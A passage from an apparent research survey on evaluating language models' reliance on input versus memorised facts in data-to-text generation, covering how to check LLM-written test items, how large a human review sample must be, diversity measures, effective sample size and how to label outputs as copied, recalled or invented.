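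The team also had GPT-4 turn Chinese sentences back into triples, which a person then compared with the originals. This method found 56% of the errors, and 63% of its objections were justified. When GPT-4 judged the sentences directly, it found 40% of the errors, and 50% of its objections were justified. Each method had its own sample of about 30 sentences, so the difference could be chance. But the approach makes sense, because GPT-4 is less likely to judge whether a triple is true when it only has to extract it.

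Newer critic models may be better at judging a sentence without penalising it for seeming false, but they cannot reliably tell whether it is true. Kochelka and colleagues showed DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview and Kimi K3 540 sentences with their triples and asked whether each was factual, counterfactual or fictional. DeepSeek labelled 45% of the counterfactual sentences factual, while Kimi labelled 44% of the factual ones counterfactual. These were mostly obscure local facts, which a tester would need to look up. The researchers found no sign that either model marked sentences down for seeming false.

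### When the writer checks its own work

*CROP* used GPT-5.1 both to write test items and to check them. For each mathematics problem, the model wrote a paraphrase and a version with one changed condition, with up to three candidates. In a separate call with a different prompt, it then checked whether the paraphrase kept the meaning, whether only one condition had changed, and whether the new problem was coherent and had a definite answer. Its instructions were to reject when uncertain. If every candidate failed, the model received the objections and tried again.

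| Outcome | Problems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded before writing because of stray control characters | 643 | 3.7% |
| Accepted in the first round | 16,148 | 92.8% |
| Accepted after a second attempt | 446 | 2.6% |
| Complete but not accepted | 143 | 0.8% |
| Incomplete | 18 | 0.1% |

GPT-5.1 accepted its own work in 99% of cases, excluding the 643 problems that it never received. Among the 143 sets it did not accept, it most often judged that the altered problem was faulty (77 cases) or had no definite answer (52). In 19 cases, it judged that the original problem had no definite answer either.

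The acceptance rate does not show how many of the accepted items are good. The critic's average confidence in them was 0.95, but Li, He and Du point out that nobody has calibrated these figures. People also inspected items, but the 95.4% of problems in the final set are those that passed GPT-5.1's own check. The second attempt may make hidden faults more common among the repaired items, because the writer can pass the critic's check by removing only the faults that the critic detects.

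A model may miss its own mistakes because it uses the same stored facts to write and to check. ChatGPT, for example, had stored the wrong producer for *The Cardinal*. A model with that error could offer the real producer, Otto Preminger, as a false answer, and would then wrongly classify the triple as false when checking it. Models from one family probably share many such errors because their training data tends to be similar. They may also interpret an ambiguous label in the same way or miss the same hint in a passage.

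Suppose 6% of the items are faulty. A critic that misses a fifth of the faults leaves 1.2% of the original items faulty, while one that misses four fifths, because it shares the writer's errors, leaves 4.8%. Both could have accepted well over 90% of the items. No study discussed here measures how much worse a critic from the writer's model family is. DeepSeek and Kimi make opposite errors, which suggests that different families have different weaknesses. A critic from another family is therefore the better choice, though it may still share some of the writer's errors because all large models learn from much of the same public text.

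The question given to the critic also matters. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025) includes the prompt GPT-4o used to check items it had written itself. The prompt gives GPT-4o the original answer, the supposedly false answer and the passage, and tells it to pick the answer the passage supports, regardless of which is correct. Nearly all the items passed, and writing and checking 29,000 examples cost only $77.83. This is a good way to catch passages that restore the original answer without inviting the model to correct anything. But it cannot catch "false" answers that happen to be true, because the prompt doesn't have GPT-4o judge whether they are false.

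### How many items people should read

Only human review of a random sample gives a usable estimate of the faults that remain. If reviewers read *n* items and find no fault, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the fault rate is

1 − 0.025^(1/*n*)

If reviewers find no faults in 200 items, the 95% confidence interval for the share of faulty items runs from 0% to 1.8%. Tighidet and colleagues apply the same bound to an automatic scorer that agreed with a person on all 200 examples, and report that its accuracy is at least 98.2%. If the reviewers find three faults in 200 items, the interval runs from 0.3% to 4.3%.

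The number of items in a sample matters much more than its share of the whole set. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* reviews a random 10% of each source that it uses without synthetic text. If a source has 5,000 items and the sample contains no faults, the upper bound on the source's fault rate is 0.7%. For a source with 500 items, the bound rises to 7%.

The sample also has to be larger when the effect being measured is smaller. If a model appears to recall 2% of the facts, and up to 1.8% of the items may contain restored truths, those items could explain almost all of the apparent recall. Lowering that limit to 0.5% takes a sample of about 740 items with no faults, so people should read every item in a test of only a few hundred.

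Reviewers also make mistakes. An audit of *MemoReason* found problems in about 1.4% of its questions, even though at least two people had reviewed every template. Reviewers are especially likely to miss counterfactual statements that happen to be true, because they may never have heard of the fact. They therefore need to see the lookup results and have time to search for themselves.

They should also read the items before anyone sees the tested model's outputs. Otherwise, testers will be tempted to inspect only the items on which the model seems to have recalled a fact. That would catch the restored truths but miss the accidental ones, which look like ordinary copying.

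## Measuring and increasing the diversity of a test set

Every item in a test set can be valid while the set is narrow. If 600 of 1,000 counterfactual triples move a famous scientist's birthplace to another capital city, the score mostly reflects performance on famous scientists and capital cities. Language models tend to write sets like this because they reuse the same names, topics and phrases.

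### Why item writers repeat themselves

Repetition is easiest to count in names. For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories from 20 models. When the models could name characters freely, a model gave its most common name to more than a fifth of its characters on average, and two characters drawn at random shared a name 7.3% of the time. In the French stories, 16.6% of the characters were named Leo, compared with 0.7% of births in the French register.

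Mozo Quesada and colleagues attribute this to post-training, when the people who rate outputs tend to prefer familiar text and the model learns to produce it. This matters for fictional triples because "Elara", one of the most common names in the stories, is also one the tested model might write regardless of its input. The tester would then wrongly count the name as copied.

A model also has no record of what it wrote in earlier conversations. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, asked GPT-5-mini 200 times for five exam questions, starting a new conversation each time. Of the questions in the last 50 batches, 34% nearly duplicated questions from the first 50. For ideas about sustainable packaging the figure was 4%, so the rate of repetition depends heavily on the subject.

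Item writers probably favour famous people and places too. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that 40–70% of the wrong answers models gave were more popular than the right one. For example, a model that gets a film's director wrong may name a better-known director. A model asked for a false director may well do the same.

Some of the narrowness comes from how the sets are designed. CounterFact has 21,919 records about 20,391 subjects, but *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) counts only 32 relations in it. For the Wikidata half of their shared task, Mille and colleagues collected 1,800 sets of triples, all about people. They balanced the samples for human evaluation only by the number of triples per input, and left the mix of relations and the fame of the people to chance.

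### Five kinds of diversity

A set for this test can vary in five ways that matter for the result:

- **Relations and domains:** birthplaces, capitals, authors, chemical symbols.
- **Fame:** how well known the subject and the object are.
- **Part altered:** the subject, the relation or the object.
- **Distance:** whether Kraków, Lisbon or a village in Peru replaces Warsaw.
- **Wording:** the labels, instructions and sentence frames.

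Wording is the easiest of these to vary, and varied wording can hide a lack of variety in the other four. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics and compared the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are closer together for texts with similar meanings. Telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled one measure of the answers' spread, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. A tester who asks an item writer to "be creative" could likewise get new sentences about the same facts.

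### Four measures on eight sentences

These two small sets show how far the measures can disagree. All the statements are false.

| Paraphrase set | Fact set | Change in the fact set |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Lisbon. | Marie Curie was born in Lisbon. | Distant object |
| Lisbon is where Marie Curie was born. | Albert Einstein was born in Munich. | Near object |
| It was in Lisbon that Marie Curie was born. | Marie Curie was buried in Warsaw. | Relation |
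| Marie Curie's birthplace was Lisbon. | Jane Austen was buried in Oslo. | Distant object |

**Distinct-2** is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number. The paraphrase set has 16 different sequences out of 23 and the fact set has 14 out of 20, so both score 0.70.

**Self-BLEU** is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many of a sentence's word sequences also occur in reference sentences. Self-BLEU uses the other sentences in the set as the references, and a high average means the set is repetitive. In the paraphrase set, all six words of "Marie Curie was born in Lisbon" and four of its five word pairs occur elsewhere, so the sentence scores √(1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.89. The average is 0.52 for the paraphrase set and 0.63 for the fact set, so by this measure four versions of one fact are more diverse than four different facts.

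**The Vendi score** starts from a table *K* of the similarities between all *n* items, usually taken from their embeddings. *The Vendi Score* (2022) defines it through the eigenvalues *λ* of *K*/*n*:

VS = exp(−Σ *λ* ln *λ*)

The score works like a count of different items. It is 1 if all the items are identical and *n* if they have nothing in common. With four items and the same similarity *s* between every pair, one eigenvalue is (1 + 3*s*)/4 and the other three are (1 − *s*)/4. If *s* is 0.9 in the paraphrase set and 0.7 in the fact set, the scores are 1.4 and 2.2.

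The Vendi score ranks the sets correctly, but it gives four different facts a score of only 2.2. The assumed similarity of 0.7 is realistic, since Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of about 0.7 between answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. A tester therefore can't read the score as the number of different facts, and should compare it with the score of a set in the same format whose facts are known to differ.

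To measure **grid coverage**, the tester draws a grid with a row for each relation and a column for each kind of change, then counts the cells that contain an item. This requires no embeddings. With two relations (birth and burial) and three kinds of change (near object, distant object and relation), the grid has six cells.

| Measure | Paraphrase set | Fact set | More diverse set |
|---|---|---|---|
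| Distinct-2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Neither |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) | 0.52 | 0.63 | Paraphrase set |
| Vendi score, with assumed similarities | 1.4 | 2.2 | Fact set |
| Grid coverage | 1 of 6 cells | 4 of 6 cells | Fact set |

Coverage has a weakness of its own, because one item is enough to fill a cell. If 91 of 100 items use one relation and nine other relations have one item each, the set covers all ten. The effective number of relations shows the imbalance. If *p* is the share of items with a given relation, it is

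exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*) ≈ 1.6

The same formula works for names. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) applies it to safety-training prompts for which a language model chose the people, places and things to mention. In one part of the data, the model made 5,279 choices and named 4,055 different entities, with an effective number of 3,538, so a machine-written set need not be repetitive.

### How the measures treat nonsense

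Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, tested 12 diversity measures on a task in which a model writes everyday sentences from a few given words, such as "dog", "walk" and "park". Three models wrote sets of four sentences. The researchers made some sets less diverse by replacing sentences with paraphrases of others. They spoiled other sets by asking for nonsense, shuffling the nouns or shuffling all the words. GPT-4o then rated each set's diversity from 1 to 5. A measure's accuracy was the share of pairs of sets for which it and GPT-4o scored the same set as more diverse.

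On sentences from GPT-4-turbo, self-BLEU with three-word sequences was right 48.4% of the time, no better than chance. Its accuracy was 73.5% on the good sentences but only 27.6% on the spoiled ones. Distinct-4 was right 64.0% of the time overall, and the best version of the Vendi score, which uses embeddings, 80.7%. On a second dataset, however, self-BLEU (77.3%) did about as well as the Vendi score (77.4%).

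Nonsense tended to raise diversity scores. Distinct-4 was 93.0 out of 100 for ordinary sentences and 99.9 for the same sentences with their words in random order. An embedding-based measure, which uses the average similarity between sentences, also rose from 26.8 for ordinary sentences to 42.0 for nonsensical ones.

The accuracy figures rely on GPT-4o's judgement. Five people with linguistic training agreed with it 80.6% of the time on average, but they saw only 70 pairs of good sets. Its judgements of the spoiled sets had no such check, and the prompt had told it not to treat nonsense as diversity. But the finding that nonsense raises the scores doesn't depend on GPT-4o. A tester should remove faulty items before measuring diversity, because a garbled triple can make a set look more varied.

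*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on much larger sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. The sets varied in the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, and how unrelated the topics were. Average distance between pairs, the most popular measure, did worse than several others. Graph Entropy, which builds a network from the embeddings, did best. Its average rank correlation with the true order of diversity was 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score.

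None of the 21 measures responded to just one of the three properties, so the tester can't tell from a higher score whether a set has gained new topics or only spreads its items more evenly. With triples, the tester doesn't have to guess, because the program that makes the items can record the relation, the change and the fame of each one. Embeddings are more useful for comparing wordings, which have no such labels.

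### Why 1,000 items can be worth 149

Like paraphrases, altered copies of one fact tend to succeed or fail together. If a model has firmly memorized that Curie was born in Warsaw, it may answer Warsaw whether the prompt says Lisbon, Oslo or Porto. The same correction applies, so with *m* variants per fact, the effective sample size is the number of items divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calls the divisor the design effect and defines *ρ* as the share of the variation in the results that lies between groups, which here are facts.

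Take 50 source facts with 20 variants each and a correlation of 0.3:

1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) = 1,000 / 6.7 ≈ 149

If the model recalls the stored value in 10% of the outputs, treating the items as independent gives a margin of error of ±1.9 percentage points. The correct margin is ±4.8. Writing more variants hardly helps, because the effective size can never exceed the number of facts divided by *ρ*, which is 167 here. More facts help a great deal:

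| Source facts | Variants per fact | Items | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 149 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 |
| 250 | 4 | 1,000 | 526 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 769 |

Correlations of this size occur in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studies when models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and measured a correlation of 0.258, so its 2,400 answers had an effective size of 407. The correlation is higher, near 0.9, in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), whose questions about industrial maintenance come from a limited number of rules, about 45 per rule. The whole benchmark has an effective size of about 130, too small to separate the three leading models.

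A tester has to measure the correlation for each set and each comparison. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) grouped the questions of a general knowledge benchmark, MMLU-Pro, into 14 broad subjects and looked at the differences between pairs of models. The median correlation was only 0.001, but with about 859 questions per subject, that was enough to nearly double the number of questions needed. For one pair of models, the design effect was 31.5. Comparing two models on the same items can also remove much of the problem, because the difficulty of a fact that is hard for both cancels out of the difference.

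Items can be grouped by relation as well as by fact. If results for items with the same relation had a correlation of just 0.05, CounterFact's 21,919 records would be only as informative as about 620 independent ones for generalising to other relations. The set would still give precise results for the 32 relations it contains.

### Remedies and what they cost

If the facts in a test set are too narrow, the most direct remedy is to sample them from a knowledge graph. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) supports the general approach of starting from real data. When a model rewrote real texts one at a time, the results were slightly more diverse than the originals, while conversations that a model made up freely formed dense clusters.

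But a wider choice of relations can produce more faulty items. *SetKE* (2025) describes an editing dataset with 710 Wikidata relations, compared with CounterFact's 32, but the dataset keeps only facts with several true objects. A random replacement for one of these objects may also be true, which would make the item faulty.

Random sampling also produces mostly obscure entities. In a random sample in *Beyond Questions* (2026), 62% of the entities had fewer than 20 statements in Wikidata and only 5% had 50 or more. Drawing the same number of entities from each level of fame, as that paper does, corrects the imbalance but also brings in more facts that the tested model has never stored, which can't produce a conflict. The number of such facts depends on the subject. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), the accuracy of what Llama 3 8B wrote about rivers fell from 0.39 for famous ones to 0.15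 for obscure ones, but for cars it hardly changed.

**Quotas** fix how many items each cell of the grid should contain. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had language models write test questions in batches and counted after each batch which topics, formats and difficulty levels were short. Further batches filled the gaps. This works as long as enough valid items exist. A relation change to Curie's birthplace has perhaps two usable versions, so a quota of ten would mostly produce bad ones. Leaving the cell short and reporting the shortfall is better.

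**Prompts with specified attributes** apply the same idea to a model's instructions. *Silencer* (2025) describes the standard method, AttrPrompt, in which the model lists relevant attributes and their possible values, and each new prompt contains a random combination of them. *Privasis* (2026), which presents a set of invented private records, reports that the diversity of meaning dropped sharply when the prompts left out the record type and format.

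Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, combined attribute prompts with a filter for redundant questions. The questions became more varied in vocabulary and meaning, but slightly more of them were faulty. There was no improvement in "knowledge diversity", a measure that treats two questions as similar if the same models answer both correctly. A tester could compare triples in a similar way, by checking whether two items split the models into the same groups of copiers and recallers.

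**Using several models to write the items** can dilute each model's habits. In the stories, Gemma often used the name Tiber and Ministral often used Elias. The benefit may be limited, because *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that different models' outputs were about equally diverse in meaning and all less diverse than human text. That comparison took each model separately, so a mixture could still be more diverse. A mixture would also contain more unusable items than the best writer produces alone. Zheng and colleagues had to exclude 3.5% of the items by their best writer, GPT-5-mini, and 14.1% of those by the worst. If all six models wrote equal shares, 9% of the items would be unusable. Each model should also write items for every cell, because otherwise a difference between relations may really be a difference between writers.

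**Raising the temperature**, which makes a model choose less probable words more often, is a poor way to increase diversity. Zhang and colleagues warn that it can lower sentence quality. Lingo and Chhajer argue that it changes the words more than the ideas, although they couldn't test this because GPT-5-mini did not offer the setting.

**Banning a model's favourite names** mostly replaces them with new favourites. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues forbade each model its 20 most common names, Gemma called 44 characters Hemlock, and Llama 3.3, which had seldom named anyone before, called 78 Zorvath. The share of English characters with a real first name fell from 52% to 20%. Fewer real names would suit fictional triples, but the repetition would not. Keeping a running count of names worked much better. The model proposed several sets of names for each story, and a program chose among them while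 avoiding names that had become common. This cut the chance that two characters shared a name from 7.3% to 0.4%, but used 3.3 times as many tokens.

**Removing duplicates** is necessary but can delete good items. Lingo and Chhajer rejected every idea whose embedding had a similarity above 0.85 to an earlier one. This eliminated near-duplicates by definition, since they used the same threshold to define them. In a counterfactual set, "Marie Curie was born in Lisbon" and "Marie Curie was born in Oslo" would probably exceed that threshold, although the tester may have paired them on purpose. Unrelated items are also at some risk, since Schaeffer and colleagues found a similarity above 0.8 in 20–32% of pairs with different ideas. Comparing the triples themselves is safer, and embeddings can then flag similar wordings for a person to check.

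Lingo and Chhajer also discarded ideas that the item writer rated as obvious. This makes sense for packaging, but in a conflict test it would remove the well-known facts that the tested model is most likely to have stored.

The program that draws the facts and the changes should therefore enforce quotas for relation, fame and distance. The grid should stay small, because ten relations, three levels of fame, two distances and three wordings already make 180 cells, and 1,000 items would average fewer than six per cell.

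## Scoring outputs as copied, recalled or invented

After the model has answered the test items, the tester has to decide where the value in each output came from. Even one sentence can be hard to classify. If the triple gives Lisbon as Marie Curie's birthplace, the model might write "Marie Curie was reportedly born in Lisbon, although most sources give Warsaw". A program that searches for "Lisbon" would count this as copied, and one that searches for "Warsaw" would count it as recalled.

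### A procedure for labelling

The tester first prepares two lists for each altered triple. The input list contains the altered value and its other names. The memory list contains the true value and every answer the tested model gave to the closed-book questions, again with their other names. Each output then goes through five steps:

1. Find the part of the output that expresses the altered triple. If there is none, and the model has not refused the task, the label is omitted.
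2. If the model refuses, hedges, denies the fact or gives values from both lists for it, the label is mixed.
3. If it gives only a value from the input list, the label is copied.
4. If it gives only a value from the memory list, the label is recalled.
5. If it gives some other value, the label is invented.

| Triple | Output | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (Marie Curie, place of birth, Lisbon) | Marie Curie's birthplace was Lisboa. | Copied |
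| same | Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | Recalled |
| same | Marie Curie was born in Porto. | Invented |
| same | Marie Curie was a physicist. | Omitted |
| same | Marie Curie was reportedly born in Lisbon. | Mixed |
| (Marie Curie, place of death, Warsaw) | Marie Curie died in Warsaw. | Copied |
| same | Marie Curie died in Passy. | Recalled |
| same | Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | Recalled |

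A model can correct a triple with a changed relation by replacing either the relation or the object, so the lists for such triples need relations as well as values. Counting the two corrections separately is useful because a model that writes "born in Warsaw" has kept the object from the input and changed only the relation.

The labels apply only to the altered triple. If that triple gives Lisbon as Marie Curie's birthplace, the tester labels "Marie Curie, a Polish physicist, was born in Lisbon" as "copied" and counts "Polish physicist" separately as an addition. A shortened name counts if it still identifies the value. "Born in Portugal" agrees with the input but leaves out the city, so the tester labels it "omitted".

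Exact-match scoring can put many copied or recalled answers in the "other" category because they use a different form of the name. Longpre and colleagues replaced the original answer with a random name of the same type, then read 40 of the answers that their exact-match program had labelled "other". Eight were the original or the substitute answer in a different form, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros", and only 19 were inventions. When the substitute was another name for the true answer, 16 of 40 "other" answers were forms of the original.

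In other languages, names may be translated and inflected. In Czech, Lisbon is "Lisabon" and Warsaw is "Varšava", but "in Lisbon" is "v Lisabonu" and "in Warsaw" is "ve Varšavě". A search for the dictionary forms would find the copied "Lisabon" inside "Lisabonu" but miss the recalled "Varšava" in "Varšavě", and so undercount recalled answers. The lists therefore need every grammatical form of each name, or the program must first reduce the words in the output to their dictionary forms.

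The memory list should include the true value even if the model got the closed-book question wrong. *MemToC* includes cases in which both the supplied value and the model's closed-book answer are false. In 0.7–5.3% of these cases, depending on the model, the final answer was still the true value.

Mixed outputs are the hardest to detect automatically. In an earlier version of *MemToC*, two annotators found 11 answers out of 118 that acknowledged a conflict. A search for typical phrases found two of the 11. A language model found 73%, but only 38% of its detections were right. The count also depends heavily on the definition. When the researchers narrowed theirs to answers that refer to the model's own knowledge, 44 of 77 answers that the annotators had agreed on no longer qualified. A tester should therefore fix the definition before scoring, and record whether a mixed output gives both values,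 hedges or refuses, because these are very different responses for a user to receive.

### The copy rate and the memorisation ratio

Two rates summarise the labels. The copy rate is the share of all outputs that state the input's value:

copy rate = copied / all outputs

Longpre and colleagues introduced the memorisation ratio, which compares only the two sources:

memorisation ratio = recalled / (recalled + copied)

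They calculated it on the questions that a model had answered correctly with the unaltered passage, and *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* follows the same rule. This removes questions the model cannot answer even with the true passage, but the model may have copied the remaining answers from that passage without having stored them. Closed-book questions are a better filter because they give the model no passage to copy from.

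The ratio also leaves out every output that is neither copied nor recalled. These two models have the same ratio:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | 90 | 45 |
| Recalled | 10 | 5 |
| Invented | 0 | 50 |
| Copy rate | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Memorisation ratio | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Recalled share of all errors | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The ratio does not show that Model B gets more than half of its outputs wrong. The last row does separate the models. Tighidet and colleagues use a version of that row's measure called the Shortcut Rate, which is the share of wrong answers on a fictional document that match the answer for the original document. It has the opposite weakness, since a model that makes only one error in 1,000 outputs scores 1.00 if that error is a recalled answer.

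The blind spot can mislead in practice. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) tested methods that push a model towards its context, using questions that the model could answer unaided but whose context was wrong. The ordinary model answered 19.9% of them wrongly, and a method called AdaCAD raised this to 69.7%. Both gave the right answer only 11–13% of the time, so recall hardly changed. AdaCAD mostly gave wrong answers where the ordinary model had declined to answer. Yet if all the wrong answers were copied, the memorisation ratio fell from nearly 0.4 to about 0.15, which looks like a large drop in recall.

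So a tester should report the counts for all five labels and treat the ratio as supplementary. Reporting *r*, the recalled share of all outputs, would have prevented the misreading.

With access to a model's probabilities, a tester can also measure how far an input moves them. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, object that the memorisation ratio gives one number for a whole model and covers only inputs that contradict its memory. Their persuasion score compares the probability of each answer *a* to a question *q* with and without a context *x*:

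ψ = Σ *p*(*a* | *x*, *q*) ln [*p*(*a* | *x*, *q*) / *p*(*a* | *q*)]

A context that changes nothing scores 0. Suppose a model gives Warsaw 90%, Lisbon 1% and everything else 9% without the triple, and 10%, 85% and 5% with it. Treating "everything else" as one answer, the score is about 3.5. The average over many contexts is the susceptibility score, which measures how easily inputs can change the model's answers about one person or place. Neither score shows which answer gained probability. A triple that made the model switch from Warsaw to Porto could score as high, so these scores can supplement the labels but not replace them.

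### Separating unfamiliarity from conflict

The labels only work fully for counterfactual items, because on a true triple copied and recalled answers look the same. To compare all three versions, the tester needs a score that applies to each of them, such as the share of outputs that are faithful to the input. As before, F, N and C are the scores on factual, fictional and counterfactual inputs:

unfamiliarity = F − N  
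conflict = N − C

The subtraction needs several assumptions:

- The three versions are equally hard to put into words, apart from what the model remembers.
- Invented names are no harder to write than real ones.
- The model has stored the facts that the counterfactual items contradict. If it has stored only some of them, N − C understates the effect of a real conflict.
- The counterfactual items are no odder than the fictional ones.
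- The scorer makes the same errors on all three versions.

The fourth assumption often fails when the replacements are random. A pharaoh whose paintings hang in a gallery is less plausible than an invented painter whose paintings do, and a model can react to this without having stored anything about the pharaoh's paintings. N − C then includes the effect of general implausibility. Violating the fifth assumption is the most dangerous, because a scorer with its own memory can produce the very difference the tester is looking for.

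### A control without memory

A rule-based text generator has no stored facts to recall, so if it scores lower on the counterfactual version than on the fictional one, the cause must be the items, the program's handling of them or the scorer.

Rule-based programs that turn triples into text used to take a lot of manual work. Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, had language models design, write and test one in Python. The finished program groups triples by subject, turns each group into a clause and then into a sentence, and runs without any language model. Two software engineers could trace a randomly chosen word in each of 25 outputs to the line of code that produced it, in about ten seconds per word. A tester could trace a value the same way to confirm that it came from the input.

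Lango and Dušek ran their programs and Llama 3.3 on the factual, fictional and counterfactual triples of the GEM shared task. This table gives the percentage of outputs in which an LLM judge found no unsupported additions:

| Generator | Factual | Fictional | Counterfactual | F − N | N − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 97.3 | 98.2 | 79.1 | −0.9 | 19.1 |
| Rules written by GPT-4.1 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 93.1 | 0.2 | 3.3 |

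For Llama, unfamiliar names made almost no difference and the apparent effect of conflict is 19.1 points. But the rule-based program lost 3.3 points in the same comparison, and it has no memory for the input to conflict with. Subtracting one from the other leaves 15.8 points for Llama:

(N − C) of the model − (N − C) of the control = 19.1 − 3.3 = 15.8

This is a better estimate than 19.1 if odd items and the judge's errors affect both generators equally, but they may not. The judge was Llama 3.3 itself, so it had the same memory as the tested model and may also score text in its own style differently. Additions also include more than recalled values, since an added "despite" counts as one.

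The control is even more useful for grammar. The judge accepted the grammar of 98.4% of Llama's factual outputs and 81.8% of its counterfactual ones, a drop of 16.6 points. The rule-based program dropped by 21.3 points, from 73.0% to 51.7%, so there is no sign that a conflict with memory caused Llama's drop.

Some of Lango and Dušek's rule-based programs failed on the GEM data because its dates had an unfamiliar format. If a fault like this affects one version more than another, the control introduces a new bias, so the tester should fix or exclude the affected items before subtracting.

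### Comparing versions of the same fact

Pairing the versions of each fact cancels out differences in difficulty between facts, which narrows the margin of error. Suppose a model is faithful on 180 of 200 fictional items and 170 of the 200 counterfactual items made from the same facts, a difference of 5 percentage points. If the two sets are treated as unrelated samples, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about ±6.5 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

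Now suppose the tester compares the two versions of each fact. The model was faithful on both versions of 166 facts, on neither version of 16, on only the fictional version of 14, and on only the counterfactual version of four. Only the last 18 facts contribute to the difference, and the margin of error shrinks to about ±4.1 points, so the interval excludes zero.

With several paraphrases or scores on a scale, the tester first averages the outputs for each version of a fact and then subtracts. The bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, gives the margin of error:

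1. Calculate the difference *d* between the two versions for each source fact.
2. Draw as many facts as there are in the set, at random and with replacement, so that some facts appear twice and others not at all.
3. Take the average of *d* over the drawn facts.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages form the confidence interval.

All outputs that come from one fact must enter or leave the sample together, or the confidence interval will be too narrow. Pham Van and Tran keep the four versions of each question together. Tighidet and colleagues draw whole documents, because each of theirs has 12 questions. Versions should also be compared only on items that have all of them. Kochelka and colleagues had 1,023 factual items but compared versions only on the 912 that had both a fictional and a counterfactual counterpart.

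*MemToC* adds a significance test on the same differences. If the version had no effect, each *d* would be as likely to be positive as negative, so the program randomly flips the signs many times and counts how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. In the example above, with 14 facts against four, this happens about 3% of the time.

### Choosing a scorer

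For a single altered value, a program that searches answers for listed names is the best place to start. It takes little compute, gives the same result every time and uses no outside knowledge of the facts. It can mislabel an answer that uses an alias missing from its lists, or one that contains a negation or hedge. *MemToC* reduces these errors by asking the model to mark its final answer, which the program extracts and compares with the lists. On 167 answers that people had labelled, the program reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.806, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It found every answer that followed the tool and 94% of those that kept the model's own answer, but only 71% of the abstentions.

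In data-to-text generation, the output is a sentence with no marked answer, but a language model can extract one. Pham Van and Tran send long answers through an extractor that never sees the correct answer, and a program then compares the result with the names in Wikidata. For triples, the tester could show a language model only the output sentence and ask which city the sentence gives as Curie's birthplace. This is safer than asking a language model for a verdict, because the extractor doesn't have to mark a false statement as correct.

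Scores based on shared words are a poor choice. Suppose the reference sentence is "Marie Curie was born in Lisbon". The recalled output "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" shares five of its six words with the reference, while the copied output "Lisbon is the birthplace of Marie Curie" shares only three of seven, so the recalled output wrongly gets the better score. Such scores can also penalise long answers. On a trial run of *MemToC*, the researchers replaced their scoring program with token F1, which penalises every word that is not in the expected answer. The model's answers were the same, but their extra words lowered the measured rate of following a false tool from 0.47 to 0.06.

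Entailment models, which Li and colleagues used to check paraphrases, can handle rewording. The tester turns the triple into a plain sentence and again checks whether it and the output follow from each other. If the output does not follow from the triple, the output adds something. If the triple does not follow from the output, something is missing or wrong. Checking the output against the real fact, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", then separates recalled values from invented ones. When an input has seven triples, each needs its own check, and a bad sentence for one triple can make the result wrong.

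Huidrom, Lorandi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Semantic Consistency in Data-to-Text Generation*, compared 29 automatic methods with human ratings of whether a text correctly represents its triples. They used 100 outputs from the WebNLG collection of 2017 and 100 outputs for newly collected triples, which none of the methods could have seen in training. Three people rated each text on a three-point scale. The researchers ran every method on the raw triples and again on "textified" ones, in which spaces replace the special characters. The table shows the correlation with the human ratings for some of the methods:

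| Method | 2017 data, raw | 2017 data, textified | New data, raw | New data, textified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SacreBLEU (shared word sequences) | 0.228 | 0.198 | 0.400 | 0.127 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 (shared words) | 0.309 | 0.329 | 0.246 | 0.387 |
| SBERT cosine (embeddings) | 0.518 | 0.573 | 0.654 | 0.638 |
| BLEURT (trained on human ratings) | 0.530 | 0.501 | 0.713 | 0.733 |
| Three LLM judges, averaged | 0.635 | 0.367 | 0.716 | 0.720 |

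The best correlations any method reached on the two sets were 0.635 and 0.733. Methods based on shared words failed on both. The leading methods are too close to rank, because with 100 texts a correlation of 0.733 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.63 to 0.81. The three judges, Command-r-plus, Llama3-70B and Mistral-7B, are well behind current models.

The judges' scores on the 2017 data became much worse when spaces replaced the special characters, although the content was the same. Huidrom and colleagues think the judges had seen this data in training and that the change made it harder for them to recognise which inputs and outputs belonged together, but they did not test this. If they are right, part of the judges' good performance on the raw 2017 data came from memory, and only the results on the new data show how well the judges score from the text they are given.

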